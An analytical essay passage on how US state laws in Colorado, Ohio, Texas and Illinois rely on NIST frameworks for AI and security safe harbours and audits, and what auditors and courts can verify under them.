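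Colorado's courts will probably never have to answer the question, because the state replaced its AI Act before it took effect. Lawmakers had already moved the Act's start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Government Technology, 2025). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026 during a legal challenge. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) gives the new law's start date as 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it.

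The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), doesn't mention the AI RMF or any other AI risk framework. Lawmakers dropped the duty of reasonable care, the risk programme and the defences. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* describes this as removing vague standards.

Many of the new duties are easier to check. When an automated tool materially influences a decision that goes against someone, the company must explain the tool's role within 30 days and keep records for three years. It must also offer "meaningful human review" on request, as far as commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output".

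Two assessors would nearly always agree on whether a lender had met the 30-day requirement. They might disagree on whether a reviewer who upheld the tool in 98 of 100 cases had reviewed them properly, since the tool may have been right 98 times or the reviewer may have stopped reading the files. An assessor could check by planting a few files with obvious errors. But a lender could meet all these duties while its model treated one group of applicants unfairly. The new act leaves that problem to existing anti-discrimination law. Colorado has replaced a vague test of risk management with clearer tests of notice and review, which give a reader less information about the system.

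### Ohio's older safe harbour

Ohio's law, in force since November 2018, also relies on NIST documents. It gives businesses a defence to tort claims (civil claims over wrongful harm) alleging that poor security caused a data breach. To use the defence, the business must have created, maintained and complied with a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The right scale for the programme depends on the business's size, activities and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of security tools.

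Locke Lord (2018) read the law as implicitly recognizing that following selected industry norms amounts to legally reasonable security, which could help businesses unsure of their duties. ZwillGen was more doubtful, because NIST's standards have no standard certification process and a business may find it hard to show that it conforms. The difficulty depends on which framework the business picks. The law's list includes SP 800-53 together with SP 800-53A, which let a business have an assessor mark the determination statements. NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, much like the AI RMF, gives a business only a list of outcomes.

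The statute's definition of reasonable conformity is circular. A programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework if it "reasonably conforms" to the current version of one on the list. Businesses that rely on certain federal rules, such as those on health data, must reasonably conform to the "entirety" of them, but the clause on NIST's frameworks doesn't use that word, so a defendant could argue that partial use is enough.

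Ohio also requires a business to comply with its own programme. Suppose a clinic promises to close former employees' accounts within 24 hours but takes three days to close one, and a thief uses that account on the second day. Under a literal reading of the law, the clinic has lost its defence. A clinic that had promised only to close accounts "promptly" might have kept it, so the law gives businesses a reason to promise less. Quinn Emanuel's *New State-Level Safe Harbor Statutes Attempt to Curb Data Breach Litigation Risks* (2025) notes that Utah requires only that a business "reasonably complies" with its programme, which may be more forgiving.

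Iowa also requires a business to spend at least as much on its security programme as its most recently calculated maximum probable loss, according to Quinn Emanuel. A business that expects to lose up to $5 million must therefore spend at least $5 million. Accountants could easily check this, but the test is very expensive to pass, the result depends on how the business estimates its losses, and spending $5 million doesn't show that the security is good.

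No court seems to have published a decision applying the Ohio defence in the eight years since the law passed. Neither Quinn Emanuel's survey of these laws nor Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* (2026) cites one. When the law was new, Weiner's *Ohio passes first-in-the-nation data protection law* (2018) reported that one of the senators behind it expected court cases to expose its weaknesses.

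Settlements may be part of the reason, because they usually leave no ruling on what good security required. Quinn Emanuel lists three large ones from 2024 in other states: $350 million from Google's parent company, Alphabet, $65 million from a hospital network and $30 million from the genetic testing company 23andMe. Crowell & Moring suggests that safe harbours can strengthen a company's position in early settlement talks, so the Ohio law may be helping businesses without producing a definition that others could use. The firm also sensibly warns that "paper" compliance won't qualify, but a business can't tell from that warning how much practice is enough.

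### When NIST changes the text

All three states cite the current version of a framework, so NIST can change what a company must do to qualify. This matters more now that NIST is revising the AI RMF. Ohio gives a business one year to conform to a revised framework, and Connecticut, which has a similar law, gives six months. Texas allows no grace period. If NIST published a new Generative AI Profile on 1 June, a Texas company that had followed the old one could be out of compliance with the "most recent version" on 2 June.

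It's also unclear what counts as a version. Ohio's one-year period starts with a "final revision", while the Texas law refers to the most recent version that NIST has "published", which could include drafts published for comment. A court would probably ignore drafts, but it would have to infer that they don't count. The Texas law also cites the profile by its full title, which begins with "Artificial Intelligence". Federal agencies now have orders to write "super intelligence" instead, so the next edition may have another name. A sensible judge would treat it as the same document, but a company's lawyer might prefer not to rely on that.

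The larger concern is that NIST can change what Texas law requires without a vote by the Texas legislature. The deletions that the White House ordered for the AI RMF could extend to the Generative AI Profile, which has whole risk categories on information integrity, environmental impacts and harmful bias. If NIST deleted the actions for those risks, Texas companies would have to do less to qualify for the defence. NIST could also make the defence harder to obtain by adding, for example, 50 actions on AI agents.

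If Texas had cited the July 2024 edition by date, companies would know what they had to follow, but that edition hardly mentions agents. Ohio's approach seems better, since businesses have to keep up with final revisions but get a year to do it. Whatever the law, an auditor can avoid most of the confusion by naming the edition and the dates in the report. An examination covering all of 2027 might need two sets of criteria, one for the months before a revision and one for the months after.

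### Audit duties for the largest developers

Some newer obligations require audits directly. From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require such audits. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under a voluntary accord with the White House.

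The accord's minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors. Until those standards come out, nobody can tell whether they will draw on the AI RMF. A careful accountant would either wait for them or agree on other criteria with the company before accepting the work. Standards for internal controls also may not set any limit on risk, so a developer could have excellent controls for approving a release and still approve a dangerous model.

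In Illinois, the developer's own safety framework is the obvious source of audit criteria. The AI RMF would then matter only where a developer had written parts of it into that framework, and the auditor would face the vague commitments that Homewood and colleagues described. If the state chose the AI RMF instead, the auditor would have NIST's wording but no thresholds for deciding whether a developer had met it.

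Because Illinois law will require the audits, the exception for legal duties would let an accountant accept one with unsuitable criteria, as long as the report didn't refer to the international assurance standard. Illinois audits could therefore satisfy the statute without being assurance in the accountants' sense. The exception wouldn't apply to the accord, because the accord is voluntary.

### What a court can do that an auditor can't

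Lawyers may find much of this worry excessive, because courts apply words like "reasonable" every day. A jury can decide whether a driver took reasonable care without a table of safe speeds for every bend. A court also has to decide only the dispute in front of it, so in the case of the hiring tool it could ignore the profile's actions on weapons and copyright and concentrate on those about bias and testing. Each side would bring experts to challenge the other's evidence. The jury's verdict would bind both sides, even though another jury might well have disagreed.

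An auditor has much less information to work with than a judge. The auditor gives an opinion before anyone has complained, the opinion covers every outcome in the engagement, and its readers may want to know different things. An auditor who finds the criteria too vague is supposed to turn the work down, whereas a judge generally can't refuse to decide a case because the statute is unclear.

The comparison with careless driving also depends on court rulings. Drivers and insurers know roughly what reasonable care means because courts have ruled on many collisions. Ohio's phrase has no such history after eight years, and few disputes under the Texas law seem likely to reach a judge. Flexible wording may work well eventually, but for now a company's lawyer has little more guidance than its auditor on what "substantially complies" means.

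An auditor can still usefully report facts before a dispute without drawing a legal conclusion. For a Texas company, the auditor might write an agreed-upon procedures report that lists which edition of the profile the company used, when the company adopted it, which of the 212 actions it took and the evidence for each. Two auditors would agree on most of those entries, and the dates would stop the company from later claiming that it had followed the profile all along.
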